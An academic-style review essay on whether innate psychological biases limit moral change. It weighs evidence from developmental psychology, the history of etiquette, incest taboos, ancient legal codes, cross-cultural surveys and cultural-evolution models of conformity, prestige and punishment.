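Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, questions whether the mechanisms for learning norms are innate. Those who think they are point out that norms exist in every society and are very important for cooperation, that children learn them early, and that people follow them even when nobody is watching. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet performs an action differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people. Sripada and Stich say it is hard to see how such facts could be explained without innate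 mechanisms for norms. Heyes objects that researchers seldom say why these facts are evidence for mechanisms that are both innate and specialised.

On her account, normative behaviour depends on two sets of processes. The first is genetically inherited, general in purpose and present in many species, and includes learning from reward and punishment. The second consists of cognitive gadgets for thinking explicitly about norms. Children build these gadgets out of their abilities to reason and to think about other minds, through social interaction.

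Children get plenty of help with moral learning. Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of everyday misbehaviour in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that adults and others often gave the children repeated, explicit instructions, as well as commands and threats. Sripada and Stich, who cite her work, reply that children get angry at a person who hits a baby even though nobody teaches them to. But a child who has been scolded and has watched adults scold others has seen many examples of how to treat an offender.

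Innate content biases could exist even if Heyes is right. Her main target is the norm-learning system in Sripada and Stich's model, and researchers who accept that system mostly leave open whether any norms are innate. An inherited tendency to feel disgust at rotting flesh could make a taboo easier to learn, whether children inherit their understanding of taboos or learn it from other people.

### Moral biases or general emotions

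Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, accepts that emotions shape morality but thinks they evolved for other purposes. In his view, moral outrage is largely ordinary anger, guilt is largely a form of sadness, and people care about wrongs done to strangers because they can imagine themselves in the victim's place. He considers morality a nearly inevitable by-product of these capacities.

Prinz supports the emotional part of this theory with the hypnosis experiment and with research on psychopaths, who have weak negative emotions. In a study by James Blair, psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. How much this failure matters depends on whether the distinction is a universal part of moral understanding, and Stich regards the standard version of it as a myth. The hypnosis and psychopathy findings concern the role of emotions in moral judgment and don't show that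 the emotions had no moral function in evolution.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Prinz and Sripada disagree less than they seem to. Sripada calls a moral trait innate if it emerges without depending on a specific culture, while Prinz reserves the word for traits that come from a tendency specifically to develop morality. Both trace the incest taboo to an aversion that isn't itself a moral belief, but only Sripada calls the taboo innate.

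The origin of the emotions matters less for limits on moral change than their effect on learning. A general emotion that evolved to keep people away from bad meat can still be an innate bias in moral learning if it develops without being learned from others. But a bias that is a by-product of such an emotion should depend more on what happens to trigger the emotion. If people never saw an animal slaughtered or smelled meat going off, disgust might not make a rule about meat any easier to learn than a rule about vegetables.

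### Telling the accounts apart

An ideal experiment would raise children with no experience of a norm and test how easily they learned it, as Cook and Mineka did with monkeys and snakes. Nobody can do this with morality, so psychologists have studied babies. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants under a year old mostly reached for a puppet that had helped another character over one that had hindered it. A replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no such preference. Even a reliable preference would have shown only that infants like helpers, not that they are biased towards any rule.

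A more practical test would measure how much evidence people need to adopt a rule. Researchers could teach some children a ban on a new meat and others a ban on a new vegetable, with the same number of examples and the same disapproval, then count how many in each group adopted the rule. Nichols and colleagues did something similar for rules about acts and outcomes, and their participants largely followed the evidence. The case for a bias behind meat taboos still depends mainly on comparing societies, which can't show whether individuals learn such taboos more easily.

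Researchers can distinguish a moral bias from a general one by checking whether it also operates outside morality. Disgust evidently does, since it affects which urban legends people pass on, as Prinz would expect. By contrast, Cosmides and Tooby found that rules about what people may or must do did not in general improve reasoning as much as rules that someone could cheat on. So the evidence for a specialised mechanism is stronger for detecting cheating in exchanges than for disgust, although it doesn't show that the mechanism is innate.

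The best way to find out whether a bias is learned is to compare people with different upbringings. Heyes wants researchers to test whether variation in normative behaviour comes from genes, individual experience or cultural learning, not merely to record it. Indian and American participants differed in the studies of urban legends, which suggests that some apparent universals are local. A fuller test would compare children who hear constant talk about rules with children who hear little, or follow children adopted into a culture with different taboos. If the adopted children learned their new community's rules as easily as other children there, ancestry would not explain the difference between the two communities. Everyone could still share an innate bias that made some rules in both places easier to learn than others.

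## Tests in history and across societies

If innate biases have influenced moral learning for thousands of years, rules that suit those biases should have outlasted others, and societies with little contact should have arrived at similar rules. Researchers have looked for these patterns in a sixteenth-century book of manners, rules about incest, ancient criminal codes and anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. All this evidence is hard to interpret because people everywhere also share circumstances, such as disease, helpless children and dependence on their neighbours, that could push norms in the same direction.

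### Table manners since Erasmus

In 1530, the Dutch scholar Erasmus published a guide to good manners for boys. According to Horning, it gave advice on dress, posture and eating, and went into detail about greasy fingers, snot and vomit. The book was a best-seller and went through 130 editions, as Morin (2011) notes in *When does psychology drive culture?*

In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), Shaun Nichols tested his theory that emotions affect which norms last. Many psychologists think "core disgust", the reaction to things such as bodily fluids, varies little between cultures. Nichols expected rules against acts that provoke it to outlast other rules because people would remember them better.

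He took the rules in several representative sections of the book and gave them to two groups of coders. One group used a checklist to decide whether each forbidden act could provoke core disgust. The other group said whether each rule was still part of the manners they knew. Morin reports that most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, while most of the others had not.

The rules probably amount to fewer separate trials than a simple count would suggest. Steven Pinker, in a passage that Ellopos reproduces, points out that the rules in old etiquette books follow from a few principles, such as controlling one's appetites and not acting like a peasant. A man whose mother forgot to mention tablecloths still doesn't blow his nose into one. If a principle survives, a whole cluster of rules survives with it. A standard statistical correction replaces the number of rules, n, with a smaller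 effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of rules in each cluster, and ρ measures how strongly the rules in a cluster tend to survive or disappear together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In an invented example with 60 rules in clusters of ten and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of rules is about 11. Chance could easily produce a large difference in survival among 11 rules.

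The sociologist Norbert Elias had already used Erasmus's guide to support a different account of the same history. As Modern Church's *Are we civilised?* explains, he connected the change in manners with the growth of centralised states, in which knights gradually became the king's courtiers. In his view, people came to find more things disgusting as standards of behaviour rose. Nichols thinks people's sense of disgust stayed the same and manners slowly changed to match it.

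Nichols's account implies that a boy who spat on the table in 1530 disgusted other diners much as he would today, while Elias's implies that much of the disgust came later, as people got used to stricter manners. Wouters, in *Manners*, gives some details that fit Elias better. Erasmus advised his readers to spit under the table, not on or over it. As late as 1885, a German manners book warned readers to clean their noses only with a handkerchief, and acknowledged the courage and self-control that decent behaviour required. The need for this warning 350 years after Erasmus would be odd if snot had always disgusted people as it does now. Nichols could reply that people mind other people's snot much more than their own, so a rule might be easy to remember but tiresome to follow.

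The advice about spitting also shows how hard it is to tell whether a rule has survived. A coder might count the ban on spitting on the table as surviving because it still holds, even though Erasmus's permission to spit under the table has gone. A rule can also be absorbed into a more general one. In *The Decline in Shared Collective Conscience as Found in the Shifting Norms*, Abrutyn and Carter compared past and present American etiquette manuals to test Émile Durkheim's theory that norms become more abstract as societies become more complex, and their findings suggest such a shift. A newer manual may have no rule about elbows but still include advice to be considerate, which covers elbows that get in someone's way.

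A more serious worry is that the coders grew up with modern manners. Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, argue that people who have learned a local rule come to see strong emotions about breaking it as natural. Disgust once helped to support American laws against interracial marriage, but many people now feel disgust at those laws. Nichols's coders might have found spitting disgusting partly because their parents had forbidden it.

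A hypothetical example shows how this could affect the results. Suppose 50 of a guide's 100 rules survived and 50 lapsed, and disgust had no effect on which ones survived. In each group, 20 rules forbade acts that disgusted people at the time. Modern coders correctly label all 40 of these acts as disgusting, but they also give that label to half of the 30 other acts that modern manners still forbid.

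| | Rules that survived | Rules that lapsed | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders find the act disgusting | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| Coders do not | 15 | 30 | 33% |

Most of the "disgusting" rules have survived and most of the others have not. This matches the pattern Nichols found, but here disgust did not cause it. The coders had to mislabel half of the inoffensive surviving rules as disgusting to produce this pattern. A checklist of bodily products should prevent most such mistakes, since someone who thinks interrupting is rude is unlikely to class it with vomit. Mislabeling therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but coders from a place with different table manners would provide a better test.

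Even if rules against disgusting acts did survive better, disgust may not be the reason. *On the Epidemiology of Sexual Norms* (2006), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, reports his student Beth Silverstein's suggestion that norms last when they are useful, and that rules against disgusting acts tend to last because they protect health. Useful rules that have little to do with disgust also survive, such as the one that puts the fork on the left, where people traditionally used it. Elias noticed that the manuals rarely mention health, so their writers probably did not have it in mind, but a rule can protect people who don't know why it works.

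Schwitzgebel uses the history of sexual norms to support Silverstein. Contraception and better treatment of disease made sex less dangerous, and over the same decades people became more permissive about it and less easily disgusted by it. Disgust seems to have followed the norms here. But many other things changed in those decades, so this history is suggestive at most.

One reader of the post proposed that norms persist until they become actively harmful, even after they lose their original purpose. Nichols's data count against this idea, because rules about posture did little harm and most of the inoffensive rules lapsed anyway. The data could also help separate the effects of disgust and usefulness if someone coded the rules for both. Schwitzgebel suggests checking flatulence and body odour. They disgust people but spread little disease, so if the rules about them lasted as well as the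 rules about spitting, health would be a poor explanation for why rules survive.

It is also unclear how much can be learned about morals from manners. In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) found that people distinguished disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral wrongs. But in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, participants typically judged violations of purity to be only slightly immoral, if at all. Disgust may help people remember a rule without making them think that breaking it is wrong.

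### From private aversion to the incest taboo

In 1891, the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together come to feel sexual aversion to one another. These children are nearly always siblings, and inbreeding harms offspring, so natural selection would favour the aversion. Westermarck thought this aversion also explains the incest taboo, because people readily disapprove of what they find repellent. His theory predicts that people who feel more aversion to their own childhood companions will more readily condemn incest between others.

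Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that the theory doesn't explain how the feeling leads to the taboo. The feeling makes a man avoid sex with the people he grew up with, while the taboo forbids everyone to have sex with their siblings. The philosopher Bernard Williams had pointed out that the people someone grows up with are not necessarily their siblings, and the anthropologist Arthur Wolf that avoiding something oneself is different from forbidding others to do it. A woman who can't bear the smell of fish, for example, has no obvious reason to forbid her neighbours to eat it.

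A strong desire can even lead to a norm against acting on it. People want to help their relatives, but many societies, perhaps all, prohibit some forms of favouritism towards family. Cofnas notes that all nomadic foragers have such norms. They presumably need them because people want to favour their families, and others lose out when a man keeps the best meat for his sons.

Neven Sesardic answered Williams by distinguishing what causes the aversion from what people think causes it. A man who feels no attraction to a woman he grew up with will think this is because she is his sister, since "sister" is a more natural category than "person I lived with as a small child". Cofnas replies that "sister" matters so much only because societies already have norms about sisters, so Sesardic assumes part of what he needs to explain. But Cofnas accepts that early humans could easily have recognised mothers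 and their offspring, and perhaps children of the same mother. The difference between siblings and childhood companions therefore seems a smaller problem for Westermarck than the step from personally avoiding something to forbidding it to everyone.

One proposal for that step is that people feel disgust when they imagine other people's incest and then condemn what disgusts them. The evidence that disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong is weak. In the hypnosis experiment, participants who felt disgust rated a student's innocent behaviour at 14 on a 100-point scale of moral wrongness, while the others rated it at 2.7. As the philosopher Joshua May observed, a rating of 14 still seems to count as not wrong.

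Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, offer a more direct test because unrelated children grew up together there. Children traditionally lived in groups of about 15 of the same age. They ate, slept and, when young, showered together, and spent at most three hours a day with their parents and siblings. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) asked people from such groups how appealing or disgusting they would find sex with each of their opposite-sex peers, and asked for their moral opinions about other people's relationships. Participants reported more aversion to sex with peers they had lived with longer.

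The moral results were mixed. In one study, participants read stories about a secret sexual relationship with no chance of pregnancy, either between siblings or between members of a peer group. Those who had spent longer with their own peers were no more likely to call the relationship between peers wrong. In another study, participants ranked ten acts from most to least wrong. Those who had lived longer with their peers tended to rank sex between kibbutz classmates as more wrong (the correlation between time together and rank was −0.34, with lower numbers for worse acts). The association disappeared when Lieberman and Lobel controlled for the participants' own aversion, as Westermarck would expect.

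| Act | Average rank (1 = most wrong) |
|---|---|
| A brother and sister having sex | 3.76 |
| Speeding on the highway | 6.66 |
| Two kibbutz classmates having sex | 8.86 |
| Converting to another religion | 9.00 |

Lieberman and Lobel concluded that personal aversions shape moral attitudes. Cofnas thinks they misread the data. Participants ranked sex between classmates as much less wrong than sex between siblings, by 5.1 places on average, even though they had been in much closer contact with their classmates than with their siblings as children. He also calls the link between time together and moral views extremely weak. This seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in rankings. But participants had to rank ten acts even if they thought several were all right, so the correlation could come from people who found the idea of sex between classmates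 unpleasant but had no moral objection to it.

Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) dispute the aversion itself. They interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutzim. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one member of their peer group, and a fifth recalled moderate attraction. Slightly less than half recalled indifference, and almost nobody recalled aversion. Many described norms against romance within the group, which Shor and Simchai attribute to fear of embarrassment and of splitting a close group whose members couldn't leave. If their interviewees remembered accurately, groups of unrelated children created a taboo on sex among themselves with little help from an innate aversion.

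Westermarck's defenders have two replies that Cofnas doesn't fully answer. In the first, *Disgust and Morality, The Sequel* suggests that people have little reason to oppose a rule against something they don't want to do anyway. An aversion to incest would then help a ban last, because few people would want to break or challenge it. This explains the ban's survival better than its origin. People don't usually make rules against things nobody wants to do, so someone would still have to propose the ban for another reason.

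The other reply is that the innate biases model only requires people who feel the aversion to be slightly more willing to accept a ban, or slightly less willing to drop one, because a small difference in learning can have a large effect over many generations. Aversion doesn't have to turn into condemnation in each person. The ranking study fits this modest version, although the other study found no evidence for it.

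Cofnas prefers the explanation that incest taboos arose because people noticed that inbreeding harms children. William Durham examined 60 cultures and found that people in 40 of them reported some bad consequence of incest, whether social or supernatural, and in 20 of those 40 they mentioned harm to the offspring. Durham was more likely to find such beliefs where the records were richer, so 20 is probably an underestimate. A small community has good reason to prevent births of children who may never be able to work or fight, and this reason applies to everyone's conduct. The explanation therefore doesn't need to show, as Westermarck's does, how a person's own aversion to incest becomes a rule for others.

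But people who already think incest is wrong may blame it for any misfortune that follows. In 16 of the 60 cultures, people expected supernatural punishment, most often disease or death, and nobody could have learned that from observation. The danger of inbreeding also can't have been very obvious, since most Western scientists denied it until the 1960s. Durham found that small populations whose members marry one another tend to have narrower incest taboos. Inbreeding is somewhat less dangerous in such populations because many harmful genes have disappeared, so Durham thinks people adjusted their rules to the risk. They might also have avoided wider taboos because these would have left them with nobody to marry.

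The historical exceptions show that people can learn to accept sibling marriage. Many traditional societies had no norm about sibling incest. Commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred to marry siblings for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrians married siblings, parents and children for about 1,500 years. But Zoroastrian authorities strongly encouraged these marriages, and a norm that needs strong encouragement may still be hard to keep. The length of the custom doesn't settle whether it was hard to keep, because in the earlier model of learners who each see ten acts, about 88% of a departure from the learners' prior remains after 60 generations, or 1,500 years.

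### Ancient criminal codes

Written laws are useful evidence because later generations can't change them to suit their own tastes without leaving a trace. In *The origins of criminal law* (2020), Daniel Sznycer and Carlton Patrick used them to test the theory that criminal laws come from intuitions about justice that are part of human nature. If the theory is right, people today should be able to reproduce the pattern of a code they have never read.

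Sznycer and Patrick gave laypeople offences from ancient Chinese and Sumerian laws. Participants set punishments as if they were legislators, or made other judgments, such as how wrong the offences were or how much shame they would bring. Their intuitions closely matched the ancient laws. The different kinds of judgment also rose and fell together, so Sznycer and Patrick suggested that one psychological system might be behind them all, though they accepted that other explanations were possible.

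Shared legal heritage is one of these. All participants in such a study have grown up under some criminal law, and modern laws have long histories. For example, rules about an ox that gores someone appear both in Mesopotamian codes and in the Book of Exodus, which has influenced moral and legal thought in Europe and the Middle East for centuries. Heritage could therefore explain some of the match with Mesopotamian law. It is less likely to explain why people from outside East Asia agree with old Chinese law, unless contact in recent centuries made their own laws more like China's.

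People's judgments could match a legal code without any common heritage if both depend on the size of the harm. Suppose a code fines a thief more for an ox than for a goat. People who have never heard of the code will guess this because they know that an ox is worth more. They also need some idea that a worse injury calls for a heavier penalty, which might be innate or learned in any community where victims demand compensation. A better test would compare offences that cause equal losses. If people and codes agreed that a guest's theft of a goat was worse than a stranger's theft of the same goat, the goat's value couldn't explain the agreement. Even then, the agreement might arise because guests and hosts face similar problems of trust in many places.

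A high correlation also leaves room for great moral differences. If x is the punishment people choose today and y is the punishment in the code, then for any positive b,

corr(x, a + by) = corr(x, y).

The correlation stays the same if the code adds a fixed amount to every penalty or multiplies every penalty by ten. Suppose people today would give three offences one, two and six months in prison, while a king gave them ten, twenty and sixty months. The correlation would be 1, although the king is ten times as harsh. It would show that both sides put the offences in similar proportion, but it wouldn't show any limit on how severe a human society can be.

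Codes may also reflect rulers more than the people they ruled. Cofnas cites an argument by Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin that the success of a belief or practice can depend on the power behind it, regardless of what individuals would have chosen to learn. A severe law could last for centuries because officials enforced it. If ordinary people today agree with such a law, that is some evidence that it did more than serve the ruler, but it doesn't show that the law's subjects found it easy to learn or keep.

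### Cooperation in 60 societies, and in 256

The broadest test is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They think morality is a collection of ways to solve problems of cooperation. From this theory, they predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of behaviour as morally good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess.

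In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic accounts of ethics in 60 societies for passages that said whether people considered any of seven behaviours good or bad: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open stealing because it showed that a man was not intimidated by others. The records mentioned most of the seven behaviours in most societies, and about as often in one region of the world as in another.

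In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals*. They compiled a dictionary of words for each of the seven values and used a computer to count those words in accounts of morality from another 196 societies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people made their living. They checked the computer's results against the earlier hand-coded results.

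The larger number of societies makes it unlikely that the original 60 were unusual. But counting words is cruder than reading, because a passage that says men admire a bold thief may contain many of the same words as one that condemns him. The one exception in the earlier study was a passage reporting such admiration. The larger survey is therefore better evidence that people everywhere talk about these matters than that they approve of the same things.

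Both surveys would also miss a great deal of moral disagreement. Societies that regard all seven behaviours as good could still rank them in 5,040 different orders. The order matters when values conflict, as loyalty to a brother and loyalty to the village do when the brother has stolen from the common store. Societies can even heavily restrict a behaviour they praise, as with the norms Cofnas cites against favouring relatives. The surveys also can't show who each society thinks is entitled to fair treatment. A slaveholder may sincerely believe in fairness, bravery and respect for property, yet deny fair treatment to the people he enslaves.

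ProSocial World compares universal moral intuitions to anchors on the seabed and a culture's norms to buoys that float above them. On this view, egalitarian foragers who share everything and empires built on conquest and slavery are variations on the same themes. That may be true, but if the same intuitions allow both kinds of society, they don't restrict norms very much. The surveys give good evidence that some universal intuitions exist, whether innate or not, but hardly any evidence about how far norms can move from them.

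Common problems could produce the agreement without an innate bias in moral learning. Most people would rather have helpful neighbours than treacherous ones, so they have reason to praise help and condemn treachery. Cofnas similarly argues that people everywhere have similar impulses and face some of the same challenges, so they arrive at similar themes even though biology would allow a wider range. He thinks biology acts mainly by shaping what people want, and that people then enforce norms that serve their interests. A society can in theory impose almost any system of norms, but one that frustrates many people's evolved desires will meet resistance and be less stable.

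In experiments, people can quickly arrive at a cooperative rule by seeing what works. Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had participants play 30 rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Before each round, participants chose between a group where members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group where they couldn't. Most at first chose the group without punishment, but contributions there collapsed as people took money from the fund without contributing. In the other group, contributions rose almost to the maximum, and the vast majority of those who had avoided it moved there and began to cooperate.

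Elinor Ostrom and colleagues had four groups of eight people play a game about a shared resource. They let each group meet for ten minutes and vote on whether to introduce fines for the rest of the game. Two groups voted for fines. Earlier experience seems to have influenced the votes. Of the 14 people who voted against fines, 11 had previously played a version with particularly heavy fines, compared with 3 of the 18 who voted in favour. People with the same biological inheritance thus supported different rules after different experiences.

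These experiments show that the benefits of a cooperative norm can become obvious within an hour or so. Hundreds of societies have had centuries to notice these benefits, so their agreement on such norms is weak evidence for an innate bias. But the experiments don't show that experience alone is enough to teach the norms. The players already had moral educations and whatever innate biases people have, and they may have learned to punish freeloaders so quickly because they were ready to resent them.

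### Separating bias from circumstance

A test can separate an innate bias from shared circumstances only if the two would lead to different norms. The survey of kibbutz children comes closest to meeting this condition, because they grew up like siblings without the danger of inbreeding. If an innate aversion were enough to produce a moral rule, they should have condemned sex between classmates, but on the whole they did not. Some peer groups did adopt norms, but these seem to have had more to do with living at close quarters. Arranged marriages in Taiwan, where a family adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son, also suggest that an aversion is not enough. Wolf found that such couples had fewer children and more divorces, except where the husband was at least nine years older. The aversion apparently made the marriages unhappy, but families still arranged them.

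These cases count against a strong innate bias towards an incest taboo. They are a poor test for a weak one, since a weak bias might take many generations to change a custom, and the people who arranged the Taiwanese marriages didn't have to live in them. Nichols's original comparison doesn't separate the effect of disgust from that of usefulness.

The studies of criminal law and cooperation hardly separate the two explanations, because nearly every offence and virtue in them affects people's interests. A survey of places where one of the usual problems is missing would be more informative. For instance, respect for prior possession prevents fights over scarce things. Researchers could compare how strictly people observe it where food is plentiful and nobody can store it with how strictly they observe it where a stolen sack of grain means a hungry winter. If the norm were equally strong in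 both places, and neither had recently learned it from the other, scarcity would explain it poorly.

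## How moral change can be fast and still limited

Between 1958 and 2021, approval of interracial marriage in the United States rose from 4% to 94%, though Americans' innate biases can hardly have changed in that time. Such biases can still limit moral change, because a bias can determine which norms are able to last without determining which of them a population holds. If the norms a population holds depend on something that changes quickly, such as whom people admire, they can change quickly too.

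### Two stable contracts

Henrich and Boyd built a model that works this way in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). They were replying to Sperber and others, who had argued that when learners heavily reconstruct what they learn, it matters little whom they learn from.

One of Henrich and Boyd's examples is a norm of fairness among farmers in Illinois, where tenants pay the landowner with part of the crop. Most contracts either split the crop evenly or give the owner two shares for every one the farmer keeps, depending on the community. Land quality varies widely within a community, but the contracts hardly vary. They suggest that ratios of small whole numbers are easier to remember than a ratio such as 1.38 to 3.13, so people who come across an odd contract tend to mistake it for one of the two familiar ones.

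Let x be a person's idea of a fair contract, where 0 means an even split and 1 means two shares to one. In each round, every learner picks someone to learn from. Learners pick a person with a probability proportional to 1 + sx, so they slightly favour people whose idea is closer to two to one, perhaps because those people are more successful. The learner then infers that person's idea of fairness, but shifts it towards one of two attractors, at 0 and 1:

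Δx = −β₀x if x is below m, and Δx = β₁(1 − x) if x is above m.

Here m is the boundary between the two attractors, and β₀ and β₁ are the fractions of the remaining distance that the learner covers.

In one simulation, Henrich and Boyd gave 200 people ideas spread evenly between 0 and 1, with both fractions at 0.5, s at 0.05 and m at 0.6. After five rounds, everybody was within 0.02 of one of the attractors. A fraction of 0.5 means that each learner ends up halfway between her teacher's idea and an attractor. If the attractor is two shares to one, someone who learns from a person who favours 1.7 to one comes away favouring 1.85 to one, and her own pupil favours 1.925 to one.

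To find out what happens next, Henrich and Boyd used the Price equation, which splits the change in the average idea into two parts:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{x} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, x) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta x)$$

In this equation, w measures how likely learners are to pick a given person, and the bars mark averages. The first term on the right is the effect of choosing whom to learn from, and the second is the effect of the changes that learners make. Once everyone is at 0 or 1, learners have nothing left to shift, so the second term is zero. If p is the share of people at the two-to-one norm, the first term gives

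Δp = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp).

This is almost the equation for content bias, although learners here favour certain people rather than a certain norm. About 40% of the population starts above the boundary. That share passes 50% after about ten rounds and 90% after about 55, and eventually everybody has the two-to-one norm. The pull of the attractors is ten times as strong as the preference for certain teachers, but it acts in both directions, so the weaker preference determines the outcome.

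A stronger preference speeds up the change but adds no new outcomes. Once everyone is at an attractor, the two-to-one norm takes about 90 rounds to spread from 10% to 90% if s is 0.05, and about 11 if s is 0.5. If farmers with even splits began to do better, learners would favour them and the population would go back just as fast. But a three-to-two contract would not last even if the richest farmer used it, because learners who admired him would remember it as one of the attractors.

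In this model, someone who learns from a person at one attractor never ends up at the other. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that attraction is probabilistic. They argue that if a learner only tends to move towards an attractor, both attraction and selection affect the outcome.

Suppose we change the example so that 10% of people who learn from someone with the two-to-one norm adopt the even split, and 2% of those who learn from someone with the even split adopt the two-to-one norm (both rates are invented). If learners have no preference among teachers, the two-to-one norm settles at 17%. With s at 0.05, it settles at 23% instead of taking over, and with s at 0.5 it reaches 72%. If the preference for certain teachers then disappears, the norm takes between five and six rounds to lose half of its gain.

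The second version seems closer to how people learn morals, since they misunderstand rules and change their minds. It also makes the limits less strict. Social forces can move a population to a norm that learners tend to abandon, but can keep it there only while those forces last.

### Punishment

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment, one such force, can stabilise almost any norm. Suppose a man loses 10 units a year by following a rule. If he breaks it, each of his 30 neighbours will punish him, for example by refusing to lend him tools, and he will lose 1 unit each time. He would lose 30 units by breaking the rule, so he follows it. This holds whether the rule requires him to share his harvest or destroy it, which explains the "anything else" in the title. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle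 of Prosociality*, likewise found that norms can be stable even when they make both individuals and their groups worse off.

The neighbours need a reason to punish. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish offenders benefit everyone at a loss to themselves, so those who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others do better. This disadvantage shrinks as offences become rare, and Boyd and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, based their explanation of punishment on this. If a villager loses 1 unit for each offender punished, one who punishes every offender loses 50 units when 50 people break the rule, 1 unit when one person does, and nothing when everybody obeys. At that point even a slight tendency to copy others can keep people willing to punish.

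The same arithmetic suggests how a norm can collapse. If offences become common for some other reason, punishing them becomes a greater burden, some people stop punishing, and breaking the rule becomes safer. A norm that looked secure for generations could then disappear within a few years, especially if many people had obeyed it only out of fear, since they would have nothing to relearn.

Drawing on work by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas argues that majority coalitions have controlled human bands since at least the early Middle Palaeolithic and deliberately imposed norms that served the common good. On this view, models in which individuals choose their norms leave out the main cause. But Cofnas accepts that innate preferences influence which norms people want to impose. A majority that governs itself will therefore probably impose a narrower range of norms than a conqueror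 or a king, who can make other people bear the burden.

### Conformity and prestige

Conformity can protect a norm from learners' mistakes. In another of their 2002 models, Henrich and Boyd assume that learners look at several people, guess each one's norm, and adopt whichever norm seems most common. If everyone holds the same norm and a learner has a 20% chance of misreading each person, a learner who looks at ten people adopts the wrong norm only about 2% of the time.

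A learning bias makes mistakes more common in one direction than the other. Suppose conformist learners mistake norm A for norm B 20% of the time and never make the opposite mistake. Norm A still holds steady at about 97% of the population. If the error rate rises to 30%, the share of people with norm A falls to 87% in one round, then to 75%, 57%, 26% and 1%. Conformity holds the norm in place against a moderate bias, but speeds up its collapse once most learners think that the majority has changed. A historian who saw only those five rounds would probably look for a great upheaval, even though people had only become a little more likely to misread the old norm.

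Prestige can keep up a standard that most people fail to meet. Henrich and Boyd's third model concerns skills such as making arrows, but it could also apply to a demanding virtue such as generosity. Each learner tries to copy the best person in a group of N. Learners typically fall short by an amount a, but their results vary, and b measures the spread. The average standard rises if

$$N > e^{a/b - 0.577}$$

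If the typical shortfall is five times the spread, the group needs at least 84 learners for the most generous of them to match the saint's example on average. Nearly all the others will fall short, but the next round of learners will copy the most generous one. This works for generosity only if people agree on who is most generous and want to be like that person, which is harder than agreeing on whose arrows fly straightest.

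### Who has a say in the tradition

Norms that authorities teach can survive without much natural appeal. The Kwaio of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, traditionally believed in ancestral spirits who find out about misdeeds and punish them. Morin notes that this belief seems to suit the human tendency to look for someone's intentions behind events, and that it survived for some two thousand years in tiny, scattered settlements. Yet most islanders have become Christians, even though they have to accept that God is three and one at the same time. Missionaries can spread such puzzling ideas because they have books, schools and authority over hundreds of people at once.

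Morin uses such cases to argue that innate appeal matters most in transmission chains that are long and narrow. A chain is long if many people pass the tradition on, and narrow if each of them reaches only a small part of the chain. In a long, narrow chain, personal and local tastes differ and so cancel out, while the effect of a taste that everyone shares builds up.

A vote illustrates the effect of group size. Suppose people choose between two norms, and a shared bias makes each of them 52% likely to prefer the first. In a group of 25, a majority will prefer it about 58% of the time. With 1,000 people the figure is about 90%, and with 10,000 it is practically certain. But if one preacher chooses for all 10,000, the first norm has only a 52% chance.

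In the parish of Warbleton in Sussex, 43% of the children born between 1570 and 1630 received names with a religious message, such as Fight-The-Good-Fight-Of-Faith. The local minister, Thomas Hely, had given his own children such names. The fashion didn't spread to New England because its settlers came mainly from East Anglia, where fewer than 4% of Puritan children got such names. The names were also long, easy to mock and often didn't show a child's sex. Hely's influence could outweigh these drawbacks only in his own parish, since he had none elsewhere.

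Children's games are at the other extreme. In many countries, children play a kind of tag in which a touch passes on an imaginary disease, which Americans call "cooties", and they sometimes shun the child who has it. They learn the game almost entirely from one another. The children in a primary school are replaced about every six years, so a game that has lasted sixty years must have appealed to about ten successive groups of children. By contrast, a song might last sixty years after being taught only once, by a fifty-year-old to a child of five.

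Morin's argument helps reconcile fast moral change with limits on it. A leader can change a community's norms in a few years, while a shared bias may need many generations and many communities to show its effect. Nichols's study of old table manners would probably have given a different result a few years after Erasmus's book came out, when his fame still supported all his rules. Morin adds that arbitrary habits seldom survive more than about a dozen steps in laboratory chains, even when over 90% of participants copy them. A habit with a 90% chance of surviving each step has a 28% chance of surviving twelve.

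The argument assumes that local influences cancel out, but some may not. For example, many states across several continents have needed soldiers and taxes, and so have rewarded obedience. In a long chain, the effects of such a shared circumstance will add up just as those of an innate bias would.

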